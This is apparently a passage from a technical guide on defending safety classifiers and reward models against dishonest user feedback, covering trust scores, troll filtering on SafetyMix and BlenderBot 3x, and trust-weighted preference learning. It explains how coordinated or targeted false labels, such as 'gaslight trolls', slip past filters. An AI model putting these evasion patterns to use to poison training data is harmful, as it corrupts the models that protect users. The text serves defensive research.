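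With a larger verified set, the developer can compare each source's data with it directly. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) defines the difference dᵢ between source i's data and the verified set as the largest gap between any candidate classifier's error rates on the two. This is the same measure used earlier to compare pairs of sources. Unlike a check, it doesn't require the source to label the same messages as the developer.

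They then choose a trust score wᵢ for each source. The scores can't be negative and must add up to one. With kᵢ examples from source i, the method picks the scores that minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/kᵢ),

where λ is a constant that the developer sets. The first term rises if she trusts sources that differ from the reference. The second rises if she relies on too few examples, so it pushes her to spread her trust.

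Suppose three sources have 100 examples each, with differences of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, and λ = 1. Trusting all three equally gives a total of 0.26, and trusting only the first gives 0.15. The minimum is 0.12, reached by sharing trust equally between the first two, so the developer trains on both good sources and ignores the third. Because trust scores can't be negative, the method discards the answers of a source that habitually lies, whereas a method with signed scores would reverse them.

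The method doesn't need a reliable majority, but like the comparison of pairs, it needs long records. It also lowers the trust scores of honest sources whose messages are about subjects the reference set barely covers.

### Sources that recognise the check

All of these uses of verified answers assume that a source behaves the same way on verified and unverified items. A troll who recognises a check question can answer it correctly and lie elsewhere. He may recognise it because everyone is asked it, it comes at the start, or it is unusually easy. Reusing twenty questions for thousands of users means the developer has fewer answers to verify, but it gives users more chance to share the answers.

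Some paid workers already behave roughly like this without intending to mislead. Jagabathula and colleagues describe workers who label the first few items carefully and the rest at random, and Karger and colleagues point out that an entrance test doesn't guarantee effort afterwards.

A check of this kind can be worse than no check if a troll passes it. Suppose he answers twenty entrance questions correctly and then inverts his next 180 labels. With the same smoothing as before, his perfect score gives him a weight of 3.0, although his later votes should have a large negative weight. Without the check, those votes would have counted the same as anyone else's.

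The developer can stop users from being honest only on the questions she verifies by choosing those questions after the labels have arrived. Steinhardt and colleagues have her rate last, so that adversaries can't respond to her ratings. If she verifies a random 20 of a user's 200 labels, the user can't know in advance which questions to answer honestly.

Random checks can still miss a user who lies only on a rare subject. If that subject makes up a twentieth of his messages, twenty random checks will all miss it about 36% of the time. When they find a lie, they will usually find just one, which leaves him with a score of 19 out of 20. That is better than most honest people would get if they were right 90% of the time. The developer can verify more messages on the subjects that she expects trolls to target, but she has to guess what those are.

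## Estimating trust when each user rates different things

Each user of a deployed chatbot sees answers to their own prompts, so users rarely rate the same text and the developer can't tabulate who agrees with whom. Dawid and Skene's procedure doesn't help when every message has a single label. The majority vote on a message is then just the label it received, so the procedure estimates that every user is always right.

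The developer can still estimate how other people would have labeled a message by training a classifier on everyone's labels. The classifier learns from many similar messages, so its prediction can substitute for the missing labels.

### A model in place of the other raters

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, turned this idea into a procedure for paid labelling:

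1. Train a classifier on the labels as they arrive.
2. Treat its predictions as correct, and estimate each worker's error rates from how often their labels differ from the predictions.
3. Retrain the classifier, weighting each label by the estimated reliability of its sender, and go back to step 2.

The procedure relies on the classifier being more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose half the workers are careful and always right, and the other half guess, so a quarter of their combined yes-or-no labels are false. The false labels follow no pattern, so a classifier that learns the pattern in the correct ones might be right on 90% of messages. A careful worker then agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, and a guesser 50% of the time. If each worker labels ten messages, careful workers average nine agreements and guessers average five, and a few guessers will look careful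 by luck. With fifty labels each, the averages are 45 and 25, and such mix-ups become very rare.

If a worker is right with probability p and both answers were equally likely beforehand, step 3 gives the recorded label a weight of p and the opposite label a weight of 1 − p. This is the conservative penalty described earlier, but with each worker's own error rate instead of one rate for everyone. If a worker is guessing, both labels get a weight of 0.5, so neither answer is favoured. The correction proposed by Natarajan and colleagues would use weights of 3 and −2 for a worker who is right 60% of the time, and its weights grow in size without limit as p approaches one half. Khetan and colleagues report that their own weights perform much better in practice.

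They also asked how to spend a fixed labelling budget. If workers are good enough and unlabelled examples cost nothing, it is better to collect one label on each of many examples than several labels on each of a few. Experiments with simulated workers on two image datasets supported this, and tests on a third dataset with real crowdsourced labels confirmed the method's benefits. So when users rate different things, the developer loses an easy way to check them, but her classifier is trained on a wider range of messages.

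The method needs each worker to label enough examples, and it assumes that a worker's error rate depends only on the true answer, not on the particular message. A troll who lies about one subject breaks that assumption. The real workers in these experiments were not trying to mislead anyone.

### SafetyMix

Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix to test similar methods against adversarial users. The benchmark creates seven types of user from a pool of 30,000 messages, a tenth of them unsafe. Half of the messages are ordinary, and crowdworkers wrote the other half to be difficult for a safety classifier.

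| User type | Messages | Labels | Share of labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct | 0% |
| Troll | Ordinary | 80% inverted | 80% |
| Master troll | Difficult | 80% inverted | 80% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% chosen at random | 40% |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "safe" | 10% |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "unsafe" | 90% |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe only | Always "safe" | 100% |

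The right-hand column follows from the definitions if a tenth of each user's messages are unsafe, except for the gaslight troll, who sends only unsafe messages. Ju and colleagues released the code, so anyone can change the 80%. Accuracy alone won't expose the safe troll, who marks everything as safe, like the earlier user who did so without reading.

The main experiments use an equal mix of helpers and one type of troll. The classifier has 128 million parameters and trains on 200 messages, about ten per user. Trolls also corrupt the validation data, which a developer uses to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Only the test data are clean. This makes the benchmark more realistic than one where the developer can tune her defence on verified labels.

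### Removing examples, users or both

All the defences begin with cross-validation. The developer divides the 200 labelled messages into three parts, trains a model on two of them and uses it to score the third. She repeats this for each part, so every label gets its score from a model that wasn't trained on it. A model trained on all 200 would partly memorise the false labels, so they would look normal.

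Example removal deletes each label that conflicts too strongly with the held-out prediction. User removal deletes all of a user's labels if they conflict with the predictions more often than a set threshold. The combined method decides on each label separately but also uses the user's record, so it can keep a troll's occasional true label.

A soft version of the combination gives each label an untrustworthiness score of

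αf + (1 − α)g,

where f measures how far the held-out model disagrees with this label, g measures its disagreement with the user's labels as a whole, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. Suppose a user marks "Nobody would miss you if you left" as safe and the model gives "safe" a probability of 40%. Then f is 0.6. Let g be the average of f over all the user's labels, let α be 0.5, and suppose the developer removes every label that scores above 0.5.

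| Label | f | g | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doubtful label, from a user with a good record | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Keep |
| The same label, from a user with a bad record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | Remove |
| A plausible label, from the user with a bad record | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | Keep |

Example removal with the same threshold would treat the first two labels alike and delete both. User removal would delete the second and third.

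Ju and colleagues remark that α = 0 gives the example-level method, but in their printed formula α = 0 leaves only g, so every label from the same user gets the same score. Example-level removal corresponds to α = 1. They probably swapped the two values in the remark, but a developer who copies a recommended value of α should check which convention it follows.

After cleaning the training data, the developer trains a new model on what is left, uses that model to clean the validation data, and then trains the final classifier. She trains five classifiers instead of one, including the three held-out models. This takes little compute at 128 million parameters, but much more for a large language model.

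### How much each method helped

With standard trolls making up half the users, the classifiers had these errors on clean test data:

| Defence | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| User removal | 23% |
| Example removal | 19% |
| Combined | 12% |
| Perfect removal of all trolls | 8% |

Perfect removal lowers the error by 23 points, example removal by 12, user removal by 8, and the combination by 19. Knowing the sender therefore helps a great deal when combined with evidence about each label, but user removal alone does worse than example removal, which ignores the sender.

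A simple calculation would have given the opposite order for the two single methods. Suppose the held-out model is wrong on 31% of messages, like the undefended classifier, and its mistakes are unrelated to who is labelling. On average, it then conflicts with 3.1 of a helper's ten labels and 6.1 of a troll's. If the developer rejects everyone with five or more conflicts, she loses 17% of helpers and keeps 14% of trolls, which leaves about ten false labels in a set of nearly 100. Deleting every conflicting label instead would leave about 25 false labels in a set of 108.

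The published errors don't show why the experiment came out differently. One possible reason is that user removal acts on ten labels at a time. With only twenty users, one or two wrong removals discard a large part of the developer's good data. Another is that example removal can delete only the labels that the model rejects most confidently. A model is usually more accurate where it is confident, and the arithmetic doesn't account for confidence.

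The defences did little harm when nobody was lying. With twenty helpers and no trolls, the combined method raised the error from 4% to 5%. A developer who expects few trolls has to weigh that extra percentage point of error against protection she may not need.

These figures are better for comparing defences than for judging whether a classifier is fit for use. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, reused the SafetyMix test set and describes it as 900 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones. If each error is the share of those messages that were misclassified, a program that called every message safe would miss all the unsafe ones and still have an error of 10%, lower than the combined method's 12%. The overall error doesn't show how many unsafe messages each trained classifier missed, which is what a developer of a safety filter most needs to know.

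### When the trolls send only abuse

The combined method failed against gaslight trolls. It had an error of 28%, compared with 21% for no defence at all.

Ten helpers send about 100 messages, of which about ten are abusive and labelled "unsafe". Ten gaslight trolls send 100 abusive messages, all labelled "safe". The trolls supply half of all labels, but on abusive messages their labels outnumber the helpers' correct labels by ten to one, so a model trained on this mixture learns that abuse is safe.

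In the extreme case, the held-out model predicts "safe" for everything. It agrees with every label from the trolls and with 90 of the helpers' 100 labels, and conflicts only with the other ten, which are correct reports of abuse. Each troll has a perfect record and the average helper has one conflict in ten labels, so a filter based on these conflicts would delete the labels the developer most needs.

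A stand-in model therefore needs a reliable majority on each kind of message, which an honest majority of users doesn't guarantee. Users who write their own messages can easily break this condition by all writing about the same thing. A few dozen verified examples of abuse would help, because the developer could add them to the training data of every held-out model. She could also look at the messages themselves, since more than half of them here are abusive, compared with only a tenth of the pool.

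### Tests on BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tested their methods on conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. They compared the methods by precision, the share of flagged items that really are bad, and recall, the share of bad items that a method flags. They report results similar to those on the benchmark. This is evidence that the methods can detect real trolls, but the test doesn't measure how much a model improves after training on the cleaned data.

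*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) used data from the deployment of BlenderBot 3 to build an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. In a little over three months, people held about 228,000 conversations with the chatbot and gave a thumbs up or down to about 107,000 of its replies. Only 19% of conversations contained any ratings, and those averaged about two and a half each. Unless the same people came back often, each person left only a few ratings from which to estimate how far to trust them.

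Xu and colleagues filtered these reactions using cross-validation followed by user removal, dropping all the feedback of any user whose reactions disagreed too often with the held-out model. They used this method in the product although it had performed worse than example removal on the benchmark, and they report no comparison with the combined method. They then trained reward models to predict whether people would call a reply good or bad, and tested them on messages for which three paid annotators had all given the same verdict.

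| Training data for the reward model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| About 80,000 user reactions | 80.7% |
| The same reactions after user removal | 82.0% |
| About 19,000 messages labelled by paid annotators | 88.8% |
| Paid labels and the filtered reactions | 89.2% |

Removing users eliminated about 7% of the reward model's errors. Using paid labels instead of user reactions eliminated over 40%, with a quarter as many messages. The gain from removing users may also be partly due to chance. If the test used the 8% of paid labels that the team set aside for testing, it had at most about 1,800 messages, so the 1.3-point gain amounts to at most about two dozen messages.

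The filter's contribution to the best model is even harder to determine. The model's 0.4-point advantage over paid labels alone could come from having more data, from the filtering, or from both, because the comparison doesn't include paid labels with unfiltered reactions. The closest available comparison is in a separate set of results on validation data, where adding user reactions to the full set of paid labels, apparently without filtering, raised accuracy from 88.8% to 88.9%.

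In the same results, adding users' reactions noticeably improved accuracy only when there were few paid messages. With about 1,900 paid messages, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.8%, and with about 3,900, it rose from 84.3% to 85.8%. From about 7,700 onwards, the reactions made almost no difference. A reward model trained on 1,900 paid messages alone was more accurate than one trained on 80,000 user reactions, although each paid message typically took three annotators.

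User reactions were more useful when the team first trained a reward model on them. In tests with a smaller, three-billion-parameter chatbot, the main reward model rated 83.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good. Training directly on user reactions raised this to 85.1%. Training on the ratings of a reward model that had learned only from user reactions raised it to 89.5%, close to the 90.4% achieved with the main reward model's own ratings. A reward model averages over many people's reactions and can also rate replies that nobody rated, so it can partly replace a filter. The 90.4% is probably inflated, however, because the main reward model was used both to train that chatbot and to score it.

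For the full-sized chatbot, Xu and colleagues added another rule based on users. If a user had written unsafe messages, they discarded any reply to that user that would otherwise have been used as a good example. Paid annotators called 94.4% of the final chatbot's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. But the new chatbot was also trained for three rounds with a new method, and it had an improved safety classifier and hand-written rules for spotting bad replies, so this gain is weak evidence that the rule about users helped.

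### Hostile conversations, honest ratings

Under that rule, people are judged by how they talk. The deployment data also show how well hostile talk predicts dishonest ratings. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met this definition. Paid annotators then judged samples of the chatbot's replies without relying on the users' ratings.

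| User's reaction to the reply | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Disliked for another reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Annotators agreed with 80.9% of likes in adversarial conversations and 91.7% in standard ones. This gap makes the hostile users look less honest than they were, because the chatbot also gave worse replies in adversarial conversations. A fairer comparison is between liked and unrated replies from the same type of conversation. A like roughly doubled the odds that a reply was good in standard conversations and raised them by about 30% in adversarial ones, so a hostile user's like was weaker evidence of a good reply, but still evidence.

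Their dislikes were more reliable. When people in adversarial conversations called a reply off topic or nonsensical, annotators judged the reply bad slightly more often than they did after the same complaint in a standard conversation, so someone who swears at a chatbot may still recognize an off-topic reply. Only complaints about inappropriate replies were less reliable than in standard conversations.

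A developer who gives no weight to anyone who writes abuse would therefore throw away mostly honest ratings. She should base a trust score for ratings on how people rate. But the classification applies to conversations, not people, so these averages could hide a few dedicated trolls who are responsible for most of the false likes in the adversarial group.

### When the stand-in model learns the wrong thing

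The filter can also fail without trolls if the held-out model predicts people's reactions for reasons unrelated to quality. Nie and colleagues, who tried models of this kind on Meta's chat characters, describe several such shortcuts. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the reaction by recognising the use. Users also tended to skip clarifying questions and reward the final answer, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. The model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

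Each shortcut distorts users' records. Suppose 90% of reactions to role-play are positive, and the model has learned to predict a thumbs up for all role-play. Over ten replies, a demanding but honest player who dislikes three will have three ratings that conflict with the model's predictions, while the average player will have one and a troll who likes everything will have none. The developer can reduce this problem by comparing users only with others who use the chatbot for the same purpose.

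Users can also share errors about safety. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from users' follow-up messages, found that people often respond negatively when a chatbot correctly refuses a sensitive request. If most users do this, the held-out model learns that refusals are bad, and a user who approves of one looks suspicious. The project corrected the feedback on such refusals, and this small change significantly improved the reward model on safety tests.

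Some sincere ratings are unsuitable for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praises a chatbot for replies that break its safety rules. The user may well have liked those replies. A trust score estimates only whether a rating is honest and accurate, so a separate safety check suits this case better.

### Replications and successors

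Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the SafetyMix results as of October 2026. The closest successor is Ilagan's paper, which criticises cross-validation for requiring a lot of computation and many helpers. If trolls are the majority and answer consistently with one another, the held-out model learns their answers.

Ilagan returns to shared questions. In his simulations, each of 200 messages went to five of 50 users, and a procedure related to Dawid and Skene's divided the messages into two groups. The procedure doesn't determine which group is safe, so he assumed it was the larger one, on the grounds that any decent chatbot produces safe replies more than half the time. The method doesn't use the text of the messages, so it needs no neural network until the labels are clean.

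The method worked well even when 90% of users were trolls who inverted 95% of their labels, because it can reverse labels that are so consistently wrong. It failed when the same share of users labelled at random. About 59% of messages with five labels then have no helper among their raters, and the random labels provide almost no information.

Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare his method directly with Ju and colleagues', so his argument that cross-validation would have done worse is untested. His method also needs about five times as many labels per user as theirs would have needed. It doesn't apply where people rate only their own conversations, because it requires the developer to show one user's conversations to others. Ilagan acknowledges that this raises privacy concerns.

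More recent work has mostly developed only part of the idea. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* scores annotators, but only where several of them judged the same comparison. *CleanRM* (2026) is designed for likes and clicks, where each response has one rating, but it models the feedback's error rate as depending on the example, not the user, and it needs a small set of clean feedback. Neither method builds a record for a user who shares no items with anyone else, as SafetyMix's user-level methods were meant to do.

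### How to test a filter

A developer can first test whether such a filter helps using public material. The SafetyMix code generates all seven user types, and ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* explains how to load the BlenderBot 3x deployment data, including the subset that paid annotators checked. These results may not hold for her own users, so she should repeat the test on her own logs.

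She first needs to split the data by user. If a person's ratings are in both the training and held-out parts, the model learns from the person whose ratings it is used to check, and a troll who repeats the same lie will look consistent with the model's predictions. The final test set should also contain only users whose ratings were not used to build the filter or the model.

Next the developer needs a trustworthy reference. People should check a random sample of ratings without knowing what the user chose or what the filter decided. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but risky, since *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things such judges miss. A user knows, for example, whether the suggested repair fixed their printer. Human checkers can miss such things too, so a disagreement with them doesn't prove that the user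 was wrong. If the developer keeps only the items on which all the checkers agree, as the BlenderBot 3x test did, her reference will be cleaner but will leave out the hardest cases.

With this reference she can measure what the filter catches. Suppose it removes 2,000 of 10,000 ratings, and her checkers look at 200 of the removed ratings and 200 of the kept ones. They find that 120 of the 200 removed ratings are false, so precision is 60%. They also find that 30 of the 200 kept ratings are false. The filter has therefore removed about 1,200 false ratings and left about 1,200 in place, so recall is 50%. It has also deleted about 800 true ratings. The developer should check who gave them, because they may come mainly from one group of users or concern one subject.

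Real logs may contain too few trolls for a useful test, so she should also add simulated ones. She can invert four-fifths of the ratings from a random tenth of her users, then repeat the test with users who answer at random, always give the same answer or lie about only one subject. The gaslight trolls show why she needs several types. She should also run the filter at least once without simulated trolls, to measure how much it harms honest users. She should choose the filter's thresholds using some types of troll and test it on others, because real trolls won't match the ones she tuned it for. Some will lie just rarely enough to stay below her threshold.

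The filter's real purpose is to produce a better model, so she should train one on the filtered data and compare it with several alternatives:

- a model trained on all the ratings;
- a model trained after deleting the same number of ratings at random, which shows whether the choice of ratings matters;
- models trained after example removal alone and user removal alone;
- in the runs with simulated trolls, a model trained after deleting exactly those trolls, which shows how much room for improvement is left.

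For an abuse classifier, she should report separately how much abuse each model misses and how many safe messages it flags, for every subject that trolls might target. She should also repeat the training with different random selections of users, because with only twenty users, one unlucky selection can change the result more than the choice of method does.

The test set has to be large enough to detect the difference she hopes to see. If two reward models disagree on a tenth of messages, she needs about 2,300 test messages to show that a gap of 1.3 points, like the one in the BlenderBot 3x results, is clearly more than chance. Those messages need verified labels, which are also the best training data she could buy. She should therefore include one more model in the comparison, trained on the unfiltered ratings plus the verified labels she could buy with the money it would cost to build and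 run the filter.

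## Learning trust and preferences together

A developer who filters her data decides whom to trust before she trains the final model. She can instead learn trust and rewards together by giving each source a trust score inside the formula that turns choices into rewards. As the reward estimates improve, she can judge each source more accurately, which lets her give good sources more influence on the rewards. Mistakes can reinforce themselves in the same way, so the result depends heavily on how training starts.

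### Two formulas for one vote

Researchers have added a term for the voter to the Bradley–Terry formula in two ways. Let ΔR be R(A) − R(B), the difference between the rewards of two answers. In Crowd-BT, the model that Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed, each annotator has a probability q of reporting the true preference. The annotator picks A with probability

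qσ(ΔR) + (1 − q)σ(−ΔR).

The alternative is to multiply the reward difference by a *signed trust* α, which can be negative. The annotator then picks A with probability

σ(αΔR).

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with α between −1 and 1. If A is clearly the better answer, with ΔR = 2, then σ(ΔR) is 0.88 and σ(−ΔR) is 0.12.

| Annotator | Correctness probability | Signed trust | Chance of picking A |
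|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | q = 1: 1 × 0.88 + 0 × 0.12 | α = 1: σ(2) | 88% |
| Random | q = 0.5: 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 | α = 0: σ(0) | 50% |
| Reversed | q = 0: 0 × 0.88 + 1 × 0.12 | α = −1: σ(−2) | 12% |

The formulas agree for these three annotators, and a vote has the same effect whichever formula is used. A reversed annotator's vote for B raises A's reward exactly as much as a reliable annotator's vote for A would. A random annotator's votes have no effect.

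The formulas differ for everyone in between. When ΔR = 2, an annotator with q = 0.75 and one with α = 0.4 both pick A 69% of the time. When A is far better, with ΔR = 6, the first picks A 75% of the time and the second 92%. A constant q therefore suits a part-time troll, who lies as often about obvious cases as about close ones, while a small positive α suits an honest but inattentive reader, who misses subtle differences and notices large ones.

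This also changes how much a surprising vote affects training. If that annotator votes for B when ΔR = 6, the vote pulls on the rewards with a strength of 0.005 under the correctness formula and 0.37 under signed trust. The correctness formula attributes the vote to the annotator's unreliability, so the vote has almost no effect. This protects rewards that are already right but slows the correction of wrong ones.

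Neither formula has a term for an annotator who always picks the answer on the left. Shejole and colleagues describe an extension, FactorBT, which adds a term for each annotator's response to irrelevant features such as an answer's position on the screen.

Chen and colleagues alternate between fitting the rewards and fitting the trust scores, much as Dawid and Skene did with labels and error rates. The result also depends on the starting point. They recommend starting with q = 1 for everyone if the average annotator does better than guessing, and otherwise starting each annotator's q at their score on a few verified comparisons. Shejole and colleagues criticise Crowd-BT for requiring verified answers at the start, but Chen and colleagues say it needs them only when bad annotators dominate.

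Doubling every reward and halving every α leaves the predictions unchanged, so a signed trust of 0.5 means nothing until the developer fixes the scale. Shejole and colleagues do this by rescaling the rewards to a standard size after each round. They report that their method outperforms several others and withstands random and adversarial workers.

Crowd-BT and the method of Shejole et al. both learn one score for each item on a fixed list. That works for ranking a few hundred documents, but a chatbot's answers are nearly all new, so the developer needs a reward model instead.

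### How TriTrust learns whom to trust

TriTrust-PBRL, the method that Hosseini and colleagues propose, combines signed trust with a reward model. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, here of simulated robots. Each annotator k compares clips of a robot's behaviour and has a trust αₖ, while a neural network R scores the clips. Training minimises the joint loss

−Σ log σ(αₖ[R(chosen) − R(rejected)]),

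summed over every annotator's comparisons. If every αₖ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty.

Each comparison between A and B changes αₖ by an amount proportional to

[y − σ(αₖΔR)]ΔR,

where y is 1 if the annotator picked A and 0 if they picked B. Suppose αₖ = 0 and the network correctly has ΔR = 2. The predicted chance of a vote for A is then 50%, so a vote for A pushes trust up by 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit and a vote for B pushes it down by 1.

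- A reliable annotator picks A 88% of the time, so the average push is 0.88 − 0.12 = +0.76. It fades as trust rises and reaches zero at αₖ = 1.
- A random annotator's pushes cancel out. If luck has raised this annotator's trust to 0.5, the formula predicts 73% of votes for A, but only 50% arrive, and the average push is −0.46, back towards zero.
- A reversed annotator gets an average push of −0.76, and trust falls until it reaches −1.

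These are the average updates to the trusts with the rewards held fixed. In real training the rewards change too, and each update uses a small random batch of comparisons, so Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the trusts must settle at these values.

The argument also depends on the network ranking the clips correctly. If it ranked them backwards, the same votes would give reliable annotators negative trust and annotators who reverse their votes positive trust. Both cases give the same loss, because of the mirror-image symmetry described earlier for labels. A robot trained on the backwards rewards would learn to do the opposite of what people wanted.

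TriTrust's initialization is how it selects between the two cases. The network's last layer is set to zero, so every ΔR is zero, and every annotator starts with the same trust. The first update leaves the trusts unchanged because their gradient is proportional to ΔR, but it does change the rewards, and every vote affects them equally. If three annotators are reliable and one is reversed, the combined update moves the rewards towards the true ranking. Once the rewards have begun to reflect that ranking, the trusts start to separate.

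A few adjustments keep this stable. TriTrust maps each trust into a limited range and divides it by the largest, so the most trusted annotator always has a trust of size 1. It also splits the loss into two parts, one that trains the rewards with the trusts fixed and one that trains the trusts with the rewards fixed. The first part also weights each comparison in proportion to the size of the annotator's trust. Trust already scales each comparison's effect on the rewards once, so an annotator with a trust of 0.2 has roughly 4% of a fully trusted annotator's influence, instead of 20%.

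### When it finds the right direction

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method without a robot, on artificial clips whose true rewards they knew. Four simulated annotators each compared 256 pairs of clips, and no two annotators saw the same pair. They counted a run as correct if the learned rewards had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones. For comparison, they started the network with large random rewards.

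| Annotators | Correct runs out of 200, large random start | Correct runs out of 200, zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

With the zero start, the learned preferences always matched the majority's, whether the majority was reliable or adversarial. With three reliable annotators and one adversary, the reliable ones ended with trust of about 0.84 and the adversary with about −0.84. With three adversaries and one reliable annotator, the signs were swapped, so training inverted the reliable annotator's feedback.

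Hosseini and colleagues explain the failures of the random start by its arbitrary direction. That alone would not explain why it did better with three adversaries than with three reliable annotators. One possible reason is that every raw trust starts at only 0.01. If the random rewards are unrelated to the votes, the first update pushes every trust towards zero and could easily make it negative, and training would then reverse everybody's answers. The start doesn't have to be exactly zero, though. In every mixture they tried with more reliable annotators than adversaries, at least 92% of runs were correct as long as the initial differences were no larger than about 0.5, which is roughly what an ordinary network would give.

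They then tried all 66 ways of dividing ten annotators into reliable, random and adversarial ones. When reliable annotators outnumbered adversaries, the zero start was correct in about 99% of runs, against 57% for the random start. At a tie, the zero start did about as well as chance, and when adversaries outnumbered reliable annotators, it learned the reversed ranking. Random annotators hardly affected the outcome, though large numbers of them made the results near a tie less clear. TriTrust therefore needs the reliable majority described earlier, which doesn't count random annotators.

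Hosseini and colleagues also tested part-time adversaries. Alongside three reliable annotators, a fourth reversed their preferences either half the time or a quarter of the time and otherwise answered reliably. The annotator who reversed half the time ended with a trust near zero, which is sensible because they were no better than a guesser. The one who reversed a quarter of the time ended with a slightly positive trust, which is also sensible because they were still right more often than wrong. The rewards pointed the right way in every run. The part-time trolls among the twenty users lie four times in five, a rate that Hosseini and colleagues didn't test. At ΔR = 2, a trust of about −0.5 would fit these trolls best, so training should partly invert their votes.

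Someone who lies about only one subject would keep high trust here too. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work.

### Tests on simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues next used TriTrust to train robots, again with simulated annotators. They compared it with PEBBLE, which treats all annotators alike, and with two methods that assess comparisons individually: RIME, described earlier, and MCP, which mixes comparisons to soften the effect of wrong ones. Four annotators each judged their own pairs, and one always had reversed preferences. Each result is an average over ten runs.

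| Task | TriTrust | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping an object into a target | About 85% success | RIME about half of that; PEBBLE and MCP near zero |
| Opening a door | High success | PEBBLE much lower |
| Running | Return of about 800 | At most 570, by RIME |

On the sweeping task, a robot trained on the true reward reached about 100%. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead, the methods differed less. That fits with RIME and MCP, neither of which is designed to handle a person who is consistently wrong.

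The paper claims better results than these methods on four tasks, but the comparison covers only the three above. On the fourth, walking, Hosseini and colleagues tested only TriTrust, varying the amount of feedback and the mixture of five annotators. With 500 comparisons, two reliable annotators and three random ones gave a return of 263. Replacing one random annotator with an adversary, whose answers were usable once reversed, raised the return to 533. The same replacement helped in three of the four mixtures where they could test it, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

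The walking task also directly compares the two formulas. With two reliable annotators, two random ones and one adversary, TriTrust reached a return of about 950. A version that used a correctness probability learned more slowly, levelled off at around 850 and fell to roughly 700 near the end. Both formulas describe these annotators equally well, as the first table shows, so the difference must arise during training, perhaps partly because the correctness formula discounts surprising votes. One task with one mixture of annotators is too little evidence to prefer signed trust everywhere, particularly for trolls who lie at a fixed rate.

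The annotators in these experiments were all programs that followed the assumed formula, whereas real people get tired, change their standards and make mistakes that depend on the subject. TriTrust's theoretical guarantee also requires annotators to share some comparisons, and these shared none. The only link between them was the network, which gave similar clips similar rewards. If every clip had a separate reward and annotators had no clips in common, training could flip the signs of one annotator's trust and of the rewards for that annotator's clips without changing any prediction.

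### Running trust scores for a language model

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, bring the correctness probability to language models. Their method can modify several kinds of preference training, including DPO. For each comparison, let p be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice, and q the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the recorded choice is correct is then

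w = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Training gives the recorded choice a weight of w and the opposite choice a weight of 1 − w. After each batch, RE-PO moves each annotator's q part of the way (a tenth in the main experiments) towards the average w of their comparisons in the batch. This updates q as the model changes, without a new pass over all the data.

Suppose ΔR = 2 and an annotator votes for B, so p is 0.12. The probability that the vote is right, w, is 0.55 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9 and 0.17 if it is 0.6. The same vote can be probably right or probably wrong depending on who cast it, as in the combined method tested on SafetyMix.

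The net pull towards the recorded choice is w − p. In this example it is 0.43 for the more reliable annotator and 0.05 for the other, compared with 0.88 in ordinary DPO. Under Cao and colleagues' formula, training turns towards the opposite answer only if the annotator's reliability, q, is below one half, although they write that a weight near zero has this effect. A suspicious vote from an annotator with a reliability of 0.6 loses most of its influence, but it never moves training towards the opposite answer.

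RE-PO's largest published gain comes from its main experiments, which used preference data without annotator codes, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's work. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, with a correction for length. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the win rate of Mistral-7B from 28.5% to 35.5% and that of Llama-3-8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. Robust DPO scored 28.1% and 37.3%. Because RE-PO is an example-level method when everyone shares one reliability, these gains show the value of doubting individual labels.

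The seven-point gain also depended on starting q at 0.9. When q started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the Mistral model won only about 31% of comparisons, which was still better than plain DPO.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with a separate reliability for each annotator on MultiPref, a public dataset that identifies its 227 annotators by code. Compared with plain DPO, the only baseline, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and the gains were similar with a different judge. Since RE-PO had also helped without annotator identities, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from using them. Measuring that would require running RE-PO on MultiPref with a single reliability for all 227 people.

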